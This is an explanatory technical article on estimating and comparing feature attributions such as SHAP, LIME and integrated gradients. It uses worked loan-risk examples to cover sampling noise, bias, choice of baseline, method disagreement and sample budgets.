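# Reliability of feature attributions: sampling noise, approximation error and the comparison of explanation methods

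## What a feature attribution is and how it can be in error

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine-learning model a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction. The inputs are called features, and in a lending model they might include an applicant's payment history, savings and loan size. Attributions are post-hoc explanations, meaning they are computed for a finished model without retraining or simplifying it. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use them to justify decisions to the people affected and to guide human reviewers. Law adds to the demand for such explanations. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), a review of 24 such algorithms, cites the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data protection regulation and the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they reject.

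Most attributions are estimated from samples, which differ from run to run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant, Alice, whom a credit model rejects with high confidence. One run of the explanation software ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top features. A second run, on the same model and application, ranks savings, checking account and credit history at the top instead, although the prediction is unchanged. If Alice uses the explanation to decide what to fix before she applies again, her decision will depend on which run the lender shows her.

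### One loan, three features

For example, suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.80 probability of default, while its average prediction for past applicants is 0.20. The model uses three features: payment history (A), savings (B) and loan size (C). An attribution has to divide the difference of 0.60 among them.

That requires knowing what the model would return if it had only some of the features. A coalition is a subset of features that count as present while the others count as absent, and the value function, v, gives the model's output for each coalition. Most models cannot run with blanks, so absent features need stand-in values. These usually come from background data, a set of rows such as the records of past applicants. To find v(A), keep this applicant's payment history, borrow savings and loan size from a background row, and run the model. Then do the same for every other row and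 average the outputs. Suppose the results are these:

| Coalition | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Payment history (A) alone raises the risk by 0.20 and savings (B) alone by 0.10, but the two together raise it by 0.60. Because of this interaction, the obvious ways of dividing credit don't add up to the right total. Adding each feature by itself to the empty coalition gives A 0.20, B 0.10 and C nothing, which is only half of the 0.60. Removing each feature from the full set gives A and B 0.40 each, which together exceed 0.60.

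The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, gets round the problem by averaging. Let the features enter one at a time, credit each with the change in v at the moment it enters, and repeat for every possible order of entry. Three features have six orders:

| Order of entry | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
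| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| B, A, C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| B, C, A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| C, B, A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.017 |

Each row sums to 0.60, and so do the averages. Loan size gets credit only when it enters after savings and before payment history.

Written as a formula for feature i, with D the set of all d features, the same quantity is

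$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change that feature i makes when it joins coalition S. MathWorld's *Shapley Value* explains that the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering. For payment history, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for B and C together. The sum is 0.20/3 + 0.50/6 + 0.20/6 + 0.40/3 = 0.317, the same as in the table.

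In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave this use of Shapley values its popular name, SHAP, and argued for preferring it. They showed that among attributions that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley values meet three conditions: the numbers and a base value sum to the prediction, a missing feature receives zero, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model raises its contribution, or leaves it the same, in every coalition. However, the theorem holds for a fixed value function. A different rule for filling in absent features has its own unique Shapley values, which can be quite different.

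Some attributions are not Shapley values. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one input and uses the simple model's coefficients as the attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that accumulates a neural network's gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

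### When exact values are within reach

Three features have eight coalitions, and each additional feature doubles the number, so d features require about 2^d coalition values. Ten features require 1,024 values, and sixteen require 65,536. Each value is an average over the background data, so with sixteen features and 100 background rows, one explanation takes more than six million model runs. With 79 features, there are about 6 × 10^23 coalitions.

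For small d, brute force works well. The SHAP library includes an exact explainer, which its documentation recommends for fewer than about 15 features that vary from the background. A feature whose value matches every background row does not count towards this limit, because swapping it changes nothing. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, the method works for any model. It can save some computation by evaluating the coalitions in an order that changes few inputs at each step.

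Features in a linear model do not interact, so each contributes the same amount in every ordering and the orderings need not be enumerated. Chen and colleagues give a feature's contribution as its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the background mean. If each missed payment adds 0.02 to a linear risk score, and an applicant has six missed payments against an average of one, that feature contributes 0.02 × 5 = 0.10.

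Tree ensembles are the important case because they are so common in work with tabular data. A decision tree sends an input through a series of splits to a leaf that holds the output, and whether the input reaches a given leaf depends only on the features tested along the path. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) describe in *Explainable AI for Trees*, uses this fact to compute Shapley values faster. The algorithm moves down each tree and tracks the share of coalitions that would reach each branch, separately for each coalition size because the Shapley weight depends on size. At each leaf, it converts these shares into credit for the features on the path. It then adds the results across trees, which is valid because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of the models' Shapley values. For T trees with at most L leaves, depth D and M features, this reduces the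 running time from the order of TLM·2^M to TLD².

TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, which is a large advantage in practice. For a kidney-disease model with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues calculated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to reduce the noise in their explanations to 1% of the tenth-largest feature impact.

A newer algorithm has since replaced TreeSHAP in XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) rewrites the Shapley value as an integral over the probability that each feature takes part, and evaluates the integral at eight fixed points. Eight points give the exact integral when no path through a tree contains more than 16 distinct features. On longer paths the method is an approximation, but in the paper's tests the error was about the size of ordinary rounding error.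 The method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on standard processors.

TreeSHAP computes exact attributions for the sum of the trees' outputs. A credit model usually converts that sum into a probability with a nonlinear function, and Lundberg and colleagues warn that no simple adjustment turns exact values for the sum into exact values for the transformed output. Whether exact computation is practical also depends on how the trees are combined. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved that when background values replace absent features, the computation takes polynomial time for linear regression, single trees and ensembles that add up numerical outputs. For ensembles that decide by majority vote, and for neural networks, they proved it NP-hard or comparably intractable, which in practice means that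 the running time of every known exact method grows very rapidly with the size of the model.

Exact algorithms exist for several other structured models, including Gaussian processes and graph neural networks, according to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026). But if a model's internal structure is unknown or unusable, estimation is necessary for more than a small number of features, according to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026).

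### Target, sampling noise and bias

The target of an estimate is the exact attribution that a computation with a given definition and settings would return with unlimited samples or steps. In the loan example, the target is 0.317, 0.267 and 0.017. An estimator is a procedure that approximates the target from a limited number of model evaluations. The approximation error is the whole difference between the estimator's result and the target.

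An estimator could draw one of the six orderings at random and report that row of the table. Payment history would rank first in half of all runs and savings in the other half, so the top feature has an even chance of changing between two runs. The average over many runs approaches the target, so all of the error is sampling noise, the part that varies from run to run. Real estimators average many orderings or coalitions, which reduces the noise but does not remove it.

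An estimator that always uses the order A, B, C reports 0.20, 0.40 and 0.00 in every run. It therefore always ranks savings first, when payment history should be first. This error is bias, the part that remains after averaging many runs. The three values still add up to the correct total of 0.60, so a correct total is no evidence that an attribution has divided it correctly.

An early heuristic for trees, the Saabas method, used a similar fixed ordering. It credited features only in the order they appear along a tree's decision path. Lundberg and colleagues tested it on trees that compute a logical AND, where every feature matters equally, and found that splits near the root received much less credit than splits near the leaves.

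Noise and bias combine in a simple way. Write φ for the target, φ̂ for the estimate and E for the average over runs. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, use the standard identity

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi]\rVert^2+\lVert\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi]-\phi\rVert^2$$

The left side is the expected squared error, summed over features. The first term on the right is the variance, which measures the sampling noise, and the second is the squared bias. There is no third term because deviations from an average average to zero. The random-order estimator's error is all variance, while the fixed-order estimator's is all squared bias, which comes to (0.117)² + (0.133)² + (0.017)², or about 0.032.

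Repeated runs reveal only the variance. Averaging ten independent runs cuts the variance to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged, and measuring the bias requires some independent knowledge of the target. For some estimators, bias is not a serious problem. Covert and Lee ran KernelSHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values by regression, 250 times on one prediction from a census dataset and found that variance made up nearly all of the error. They could prove that KernelSHAP converges on the target as the number of samples grows, but not that it is unbiased for any finite number of samples, so the evidence that its bias is small in practice is empirical.

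### Four reasons why two attributions differ

When two attributions disagree, the computations often had different targets, and drawing more samples would not remove that difference. For example, one lender might use all past applicants as background data and another only those it approved. Both could compute exact Shapley values for the same applicant and model and get different but correct results, because each compares the applicant with a different group. Different methods disagree for a similar reason. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that in a comparison of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical order.

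If two attributions have the same target, model and input, any difference between them is approximation error, and a larger budget can reduce the noisy part of it. Whether a difference is approximation error or a change of target depends on the comparison the user has declared. Suppose the software compares the input with 100 rows drawn from the training set. Redrawing the rows produces sampling noise if they stand in for the whole set to save time, but it changes the target if the user intended a comparison with those particular rows. Hwang and colleagues redrew the background rows in this way. On their datasets with ten features or fewer, their budget of 1,024 coalitions covered every possible coalition, so sampling of coalitions could not explain the disagreement between runs.

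Retraining a model can also change its attributions. A second model with the same overall accuracy may rely on different features, and its attributions should then differ. Hwang and colleagues varied the random seeds for training and for explanation separately. On their two small datasets, of 392 and 988 rows, retraining usually changed the attributions more than rerunning the explainer did. On the two large ones, of about 45,000 rows each, rerunning the explainer changed them more. A lender that retrains every month and explains each decision once can't tell whether a change in attributions came from the new model or from the explainer's randomness.

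Finally, an attribution may differ because the input has changed. A slightly larger savings balance can move an applicant across a threshold in the model, and then a new attribution is correct. A changed attribution can also be a sign of fragility. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that deliberate manipulation can produce almost any attribution map for an image while barely changing the prediction. In both cases, the two attributions are for different inputs, so comparing them does not measure the estimator's error.

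### Stable and wrong, accurate and unfaithful

Stability means that an attribution changes little when something that should not matter, such as the random seed, changes. It is easy to check, which may be why people rely on it, but a stable attribution can still be in error. One example is path-dependent TreeSHAP, a popular version of TreeSHAP that uses no background rows. When a feature is absent, the algorithm follows both branches of each split on that feature and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. The result is repeatable, but Chen and colleagues class it as a biased estimate of the conditional target, in which absent features take values that fit the present ones. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that it can explain equivalent trees differently.

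A tiny model makes the problem concrete. Let the output be 1 when two yes-or-no features, X and Y, are both yes, and 0 otherwise. Of 100 training rows, 40 have both, 10 have only X, 10 have only Y and 40 have neither. A tree can test X first or Y first and compute the same function. For an input with both features, the path-dependent method works out as follows:

| | Credit to X | Credit to Y |
|---|---|---|
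| Tree that tests X first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Tree that tests Y first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Exact, absent values from all background rows | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Exact, absent values conditional on present ones | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The features play the same role, and either exact calculation treats them equally. The path-dependent attributions reflect which split happened to come first in the tree, and rerunning the calculation would give exactly the same values.

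Hwang and colleagues found a milder form of this on real data. Some users replace sampled background rows with cluster centres from the K-Means algorithm, and reruns then agree closely. On a credit dataset with ten features, the study compared such attributions for a decision tree with a reference value that used the full training set as background. The top three features differed by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for randomly drawn rows. If the user wanted the full training set as the comparison, this difference is bias, and the attributions were stable but usually wrong about the top features. If the user meant to compare against the cluster centres, the attributions had a different target.

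An attribution can match its target accurately and still mislead about the model. Faithfulness is how well an attribution describes the model's behaviour under a stated test. Chen and colleagues discuss a mortality model that does not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still give the index high importance, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which do influence the prediction. More computation would not remove this credit, because it is part of the target itself. The attribution fails if the test is whether changing body mass index alone changes the output. But the same spreading of credit may be useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through features that correlate with it.

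## Choosing and recording what the attribution should measure

The error of an attribution is undefined until the user specifies what the attribution should measure. For Shapley values, that means choosing the output to explain, the background data and the rule for filling in absent features. Any of these choices can change which feature ranks first. If the user doesn't make them, the software uses its defaults.

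### The output and the comparison group

A classifier's output can be a probability p or its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), also called the logit. Many models add up contributions in log-odds and convert the total to a probability at the end. Suppose a model of this kind compares an applicant with one reference applicant, whose log-odds of default are −0.5 (a probability of 0.38). Missed payments add 2.0 to the log-odds, savings subtract 2.1 and loan size adds 1.0, so the applicant ends at 0.4 (a probability of 0.60). The exact Shapley values are:

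| Output explained | Missed payments | Savings | Loan size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +2.000 | −2.100 | +1.000 | +0.900 |
| Probability | +0.388 | −0.364 | +0.197 | +0.221 |

Savings has the largest attribution in magnitude when the output is measured in log-odds, but missed payments ranks first when it is measured as a probability. The ranking changes because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is steep near a probability of 0.5 and flat near 0 and 1, so a feature's effect on the probability depends on which features were added before it.

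According to SHAP's current documentation, the library's tool for tree models explains the "raw" output by default, which is the log-odds for most boosted-tree classifiers. Its model-agnostic explainer has a separate setting that switches between the model's own output scale and the logit.

The background data can change the sign of an attribution. Suppose the average income is $40,000 among all applicants and $60,000 among approved applicants. An income of $45,000 is above the first average and below the second, so in a linear model it counts for the applicant with one background and against the applicant with the other.

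Some methods compare the input with a single reference point, called a baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite work on integrated gradients in which switching the baseline from zeros to the mean input could reverse the sign of the attribution for most features. The baseline also affects some of the scores used to test faithfulness.

There is no agreed default baseline. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, compare an attribution without a baseline to a speed without a reference object. For images they favour an all-zero (black) input, because pixel values start at zero. Sarpong and Commey consider the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. The case against black seems stronger, because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's result by its difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore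 always gets an attribution of zero, even if the model recognises an object by its dark shape.

### Two ways to fill in absent features

Let x_S be the applicant's values for the features in coalition S, and let X be a random row from the data. The two main value functions are

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

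where S̄ is the set of absent features. The marginal version is the one in the loan example, which borrows the absent values from every background row. The conditional version averages only over people who already share the applicant's values for S. Papers also call them interventional and observational. They agree when the features are independent.

With correlated features they can differ a great deal. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the case of a linear model β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The marginal Shapley value of the first feature is β₁x₁. The conditional value, for normally distributed data, is

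$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2)$$

For example, suppose a risk score is 0.10 times an applicant's debt, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The model does not use the number of credit cards, which has a correlation of 0.8 with debt. The applicant is 1 standard deviation above the mean in debt and 1.5 above in number of cards.

| | v(none) | v(debt) | v(cards) | v(both) | Credit to debt | Credit to cards |
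|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Someone with that many cards probably has a lot of debt, so the expected score given the cards alone is 0.12. The conditional attribution therefore ranks cards first, although the model never uses that feature. Both rows are exact. Rozenfeld notes that the conditional result does not break the Shapley rule that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing, because the rule applies to the value function v, which changes when cards are added.

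### True to the model or true to the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. If someone sets one input by hand, the others keep their usual distribution, and averaging over that distribution gives the marginal formula. In their example, two binary features are always equal and the model returns the first. When both are 1, the marginal version gives the first feature 0.5 and the second 0, while the conditional version gives each 0.25.

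Rozenfeld extends the argument by showing that, with two features, the conditional Shapley values equal the average of two causal accounts, one in which the first feature influences the second and one in which the second influences the first. The features may not influence each other at all, so Rozenfeld concludes that using the conditional values confuses correlation with causation.

Critics of the marginal version usually object that it creates impossible inputs, such as a 14-year-old with a driving licence. Such cases do not appear in the training data, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation. The impossible inputs also make deliberate deception possible. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates when applied to real people but gives acceptable outputs for the artificial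 combinations that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations show no discrimination.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they give an example for each side. The first is a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to the average one at a time, up to ten features. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default much faster than the conditional ranking. This result is nearly true by definition, since a feature's marginal attribution in a linear model is the change produced by resetting that feature, but that change is also what a rejected applicant wants to know about this particular model.

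In the second example, Chen, Janizek and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to put weight on one gene in a correlated group and none on the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. A biologist wants the genes that matter in the patient, and which of several near-duplicates the Lasso gives weight to is largely arbitrary. But the advantage of conditional values depends partly on the model. An Elastic Net spreads weight across correlated genes, so even marginal values divide the credit among them.

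The marginal version is the better default for explaining a lending decision, because the decision came from the model. A scientist studying the data may reasonably choose the conditional version. Readers cannot assume which version a report uses, because Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) also describes newer value functions that replace conditional expectations with projections that account for dependence between features.

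The conditional version also adds a source of error, because the user usually has to estimate its distribution. A poor estimate causes bias that sampling more coalitions will not remove. Conditional estimates can also be noisier. In simulations with a three-feature linear model, Chen, Janizek and colleagues found that these estimates had no variance when the features were independent and converged more slowly as correlation rose.

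### Why K-means changes the target

SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set as background data for small problems, and a single reference value or a K-means summary for larger ones. K-means groups similar rows and replaces each group with its centre, weighted by the group's size. The marginal formula averages over the background data, so the centres define a different target from the full training set, as Hwang and colleagues point out.

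Suppose three past applicants have savings of $1,000, $2,000 and $9,000, and the model adds 0.30 to the risk when savings are below $5,000. The average addition across the three applicants is 0.20. A single K-means centre lies at $4,000, where the model adds 0.30. Every run with that centre returns 0.30, so there is no sampling noise, but the result is 0.10 too high if the intended comparison is with all three applicants. One randomly drawn applicant would give 0.30 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, which is noisy but averages 0.20.

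A linear model would not show this effect, because weighted centres preserve the average of each feature. For other models, using more centres usually narrows the gap, but sampling more coalitions does not.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what happens when users apply different methods to the same prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most interviewees judged disagreement by comparing the top features, their order and their signs, and all but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

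The study then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. It used two tabular datasets (COMPAS, with seven features for 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features for 1,000 loan applicants), a set of news articles, and images. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. Agreement varied enormously:

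| Data and model | What was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | Rank correlation, all features | Negative for multiple defendants in 10 of 15 method pairs |
| News, neural network | Share of top 11 words in the same position | Below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Images, neural network | LIME and KernelSHAP, image segments | Rank correlation 0.90 |
| Images, neural network | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, single pixels | Rank correlation 0.001 |

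Krishna and colleagues give no overall median, although Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5. The choice of measure also matters. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues also measured the fraction of the top five features that two methods shared. Any two sets of five drawn from seven features share at least three, so this fraction cannot fall below 0.6.

Sampling noise does not explain most of this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing much, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. On COMPAS, KernelSHAP covered all 128 coalitions, so its Shapley values were exact.

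The methods disagree because they compute different quantities. In a linear model, the plain gradient gives feature i its coefficient βᵢ, which is the same for every input. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give βᵢxᵢ. Marginal SHAP gives βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the background mean. This fits the results on COMPAS, where integrated gradients agreed closely with gradient times input and disagreed with the plain gradient.

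Whether more computation helps depends on the cause:

| Why two attributions differ | What removes the difference |
|---|---|
| Random coalitions or feature orderings | More samples, or an average of several runs |
| Too few steps in integrated gradients | More steps |
| Random background rows standing in for a full dataset | More rows |
| K-means centres standing in for a full dataset | The full dataset, or enough random rows |
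| A poor estimate of the conditional distribution | A better estimate of that distribution |
| Different outputs, baselines or value functions | Agreement on one target |
| Methods that define importance differently | Choosing the method that fits the question |

Sarpong and Commey suggest a sensible order for investigating a disagreement between two methods. The first step is to check that both explain the same output in the same units, such as pixels or image segments. The second is to compare their value functions and baselines, and the third is to measure each method's approximation error against a higher-budget run.

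Users rarely have such a procedure. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 participants compared pairs of explanations and chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of disagreements, often because it was familiar or had a respected theory behind it. The paper's most quoted figure, that 86% of respondents either resolve disagreements with arbitrary rules or don't know how to resolve them, comes from only 14 people. Seven relied on personal rules, five had no method, and two used a measure of faithfulness.

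### What the impossibility theorem proves

Even if every method gave the same attribution, it might not answer the user's question. For example, a user might want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's predicted risk. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study questions of this kind, about how the output changes when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value and the others stay fixed. They prove that, for rich enough models, many attributions can be no better than guessing the answer.

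The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline distribution. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature receives the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

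- The feature can take any value in an interval wider than xⱼ ± δ, and the baseline distribution gives positive probability to the part of that interval outside xⱼ ± δ.
- For each of the two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, the model class contains every function that follows the behaviour within xⱼ ± δ and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it. Moderately large neural networks with standard ReLU units meet this condition when the behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

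Now take any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between the two behaviours. Let specificity be its lowest probability of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest among models with the second. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule can beat random guessing in this worst-case sense.

A model with one feature shows why. Its complete attribution is f(x) minus the average output. If two models both output 0.5 for this applicant and 0.2 on average, both attributions are 0.3, even if one model's output rises with the feature near the applicant's value and the other's falls. No rule that uses only the attribution can distinguish the two models. A larger budget would not help, because the attributions are already exact.

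This result describes the worst case and does not prove that the attributions of a given trained model are misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on eight real datasets, with ten networks per dataset and changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing both at detecting whether a feature had an effect and at finding the effect's direction. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

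Several approaches still work despite the theorem. Most attribution methods correctly recover the behaviour of linear models, and the gradient works for sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model can answer the applicant's question directly by changing the income, keeping everything else fixed and looking at the new output. The theorem also does not invalidate an attribution as a division of the difference from the baseline.

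In the models that the proof constructs, every complete and linear method gives the feature in question the same attribution. The result therefore doesn't prove that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey read it that way. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a separate theorem about rankings of strongly correlated features when equally good models rely on different ones.

### A record for one attribution

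Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist in July 2026 as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. The table applies it to an invented case in which a lender uses KernelSHAP to explain a neural network's assessment of one applicant.

| Item | What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, input and output explained | Credit network, March version; applicant 1042; log-odds of default |
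| R2 | Features, grouping and display | 20 application fields, with signed values |
| R3 | Baseline or background data | 100 random rows, standing in for all 40,000 past applicants |
| R4 | Value function | Marginal |
| R5 | Path or sampling design | Coalitions drawn with KernelSHAP's weights |
| R6 | Mathematical properties | Values sum to the difference from the average output; other Shapley properties hold approximately |
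| R7 | Approximation and randomness | 2,000 coalitions per run; seeds 1 to 10; standard deviation for each feature |
| R8 | Sanity check | Attributions changed almost completely after randomising the network's weights |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | Change in log-odds after resetting the top three features; change in attributions after small changes to the input |
| R10 | Known failure modes | Income and debt ratio are correlated, so some filled-in applicants are unrealistic |

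R1 needs particular care. One of Sarpong and Commey's examples gives the probability of default as the output and exact TreeSHAP as the method. Since TreeSHAP is exact only for the sum of the trees' outputs, a reader cannot be sure whether the attributions are for the probability or the log-odds.

R7 already recommends reporting sample sizes and, where feasible, seeds and variance. For sampled explanations, all of these should be compulsory, along with the number of runs and the software version. The record should also specify what the budget counts. In the example, 2,000 coalitions with 100 background rows each require 200,000 model evaluations per run, so "2,000 samples" would be ambiguous by a factor of 100.

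A recorded seed does not always make a run repeatable. Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's seed for drawing coalitions had no effect when the software sampled only some of them. Readers need the number of runs to know whether the values are an average of ten runs or the result of one. If the lender ran the explainer several times and kept a single result, the record should include how the lender chose it.

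The software version matters because defaults change. Janzing and colleagues note that SHAP's tree explainer switched to the marginal approach they recommend. Its setting for absent features now defaults to "auto", whereas another build of the SHAP documentation lists "interventional". The R package kernelshap has relaxed its stopping rule and removed one sampling scheme, according to ModelOriented's change log. Since version 0.7.0, users can also omit the background data, in which case the package draws a random background from the rows being explained if there are at least 50.

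## Setting the sample budget for Shapley values

After choosing the target, the user has to decide how many samples to draw. The right number depends on how much a feature's contribution varies across coalitions. That variation differs between models and between applicants, so no fixed number suits every case. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP are the standard estimators for models without a fast exact method. With either one, the user can estimate the remaining noise during the run and set the budget accordingly.

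### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value but uses a random selection of orderings instead of all of them:

1. Record v with every feature absent.
2. Put the features in a random order.
3. Switch them on one at a time in that order, record v after each step, and credit each feature with the change.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and average each feature's credits.

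The course notes *SHAP Computation* give a version that handles one feature at a time. For each ordering, it needs the value of v for the features that come earlier, both with and without the feature being credited. Crediting all d features in one pass through the ordering takes d + 1 values instead of 2d.

Every ordering is equally likely, so a feature's expected credit from one random ordering is its Shapley value. The estimator is therefore unbiased at any sample size, and its sampling noise depends on how much the credits vary between orderings.

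In the loan example, payment history (A) gets 0.20 in three of the six orderings, 0.40 in two and 0.50 in one, with an average of 0.317. The variance of its credit is

$$\sigma_A^2=\frac{3(0.20-0.317)^2+2(0.40-0.317)^2+(0.50-0.317)^2}{6}=0.0147$$

The average of n random orderings has a standard error of σ/√n. Payment history has a variance of about 0.0147, so a standard error of 0.01 takes 0.0147/0.01² orderings, which rounds up to 148. The same standard error takes 189 orderings for savings (B), which has a variance of 0.0189, and only 14 for loan size (C). One run estimates all three features, so the noisiest one determines the budget. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orderings before rounding, so a standard error of 0.005 takes 589 for payment history. With three features, it would be quicker to list all six orderings, but the small example makes the answer easy to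 check.

In practice the user has to estimate σ from the sampled credits. For large n the Shapley estimate is approximately normally distributed, so about 95% of runs give an estimate within two standard errors of the target. With 148 orderings, a run would usually give an estimate for payment history between 0.297 and 0.337.

### Pairing each ordering with its reverse

Running each random ordering both forwards and backwards, then averaging the two results, makes permutation sampling much more efficient. A feature that enters early in one direction enters late in the other, so a low credit tends to offset a high one.

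| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.017 |

The variance of A's credit falls from 0.0147 to 0.00056, so a standard error of 0.01 now needs 6 pairs, or 12 orderings instead of 148. When calculating the standard error, the user should treat each pair's average as one observation, because the two orderings in a pair are not independent.

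If features interact at most two at a time, averaging over one ordering and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values. For example, payment history and savings together raise the risk by 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects. Whichever of the two enters later in an ordering gets the whole 0.30, and the other gets it in the reversed ordering. The average gives each feature 0.15, the same split as the Shapley value.

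Pairing does not split an interaction among three features equally. The last of the three to enter gets all of it, and the feature that entered first gets it when the order is reversed. The average gives half to each of these two and nothing to the middle feature, whereas the Shapley value gives each a third. In the loan example, a three-way interaction of −0.10 causes all of the noise that remains after pairing. If v(ABC) were 0.90 instead of 0.80, this interaction would be zero, and every pair would return the exact values of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.05.

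The manual for the SHAP library had stated this property without a proof. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved it, along with a useful extension. If some features interact only two at a time and only with each other, one pair gives their exact values, however complicated the rest of the model is. In a five-feature example, one pair gave the first two features their exact values, −0.8153 and −0.1830. The fourth feature, which belonged to a more complicated group, got 1.48 instead of its true value of 0.60.

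The number of samples needed depends on the output scale. A credit model that adds up contributions in log-odds has no interactions on that scale, so even one unpaired ordering gives exact Shapley values. The same model's features do interact on the probability scale, so sampling leaves some noise. A user who is free to choose the scale can sometimes avoid this noise.

### KernelSHAP as a weighted regression

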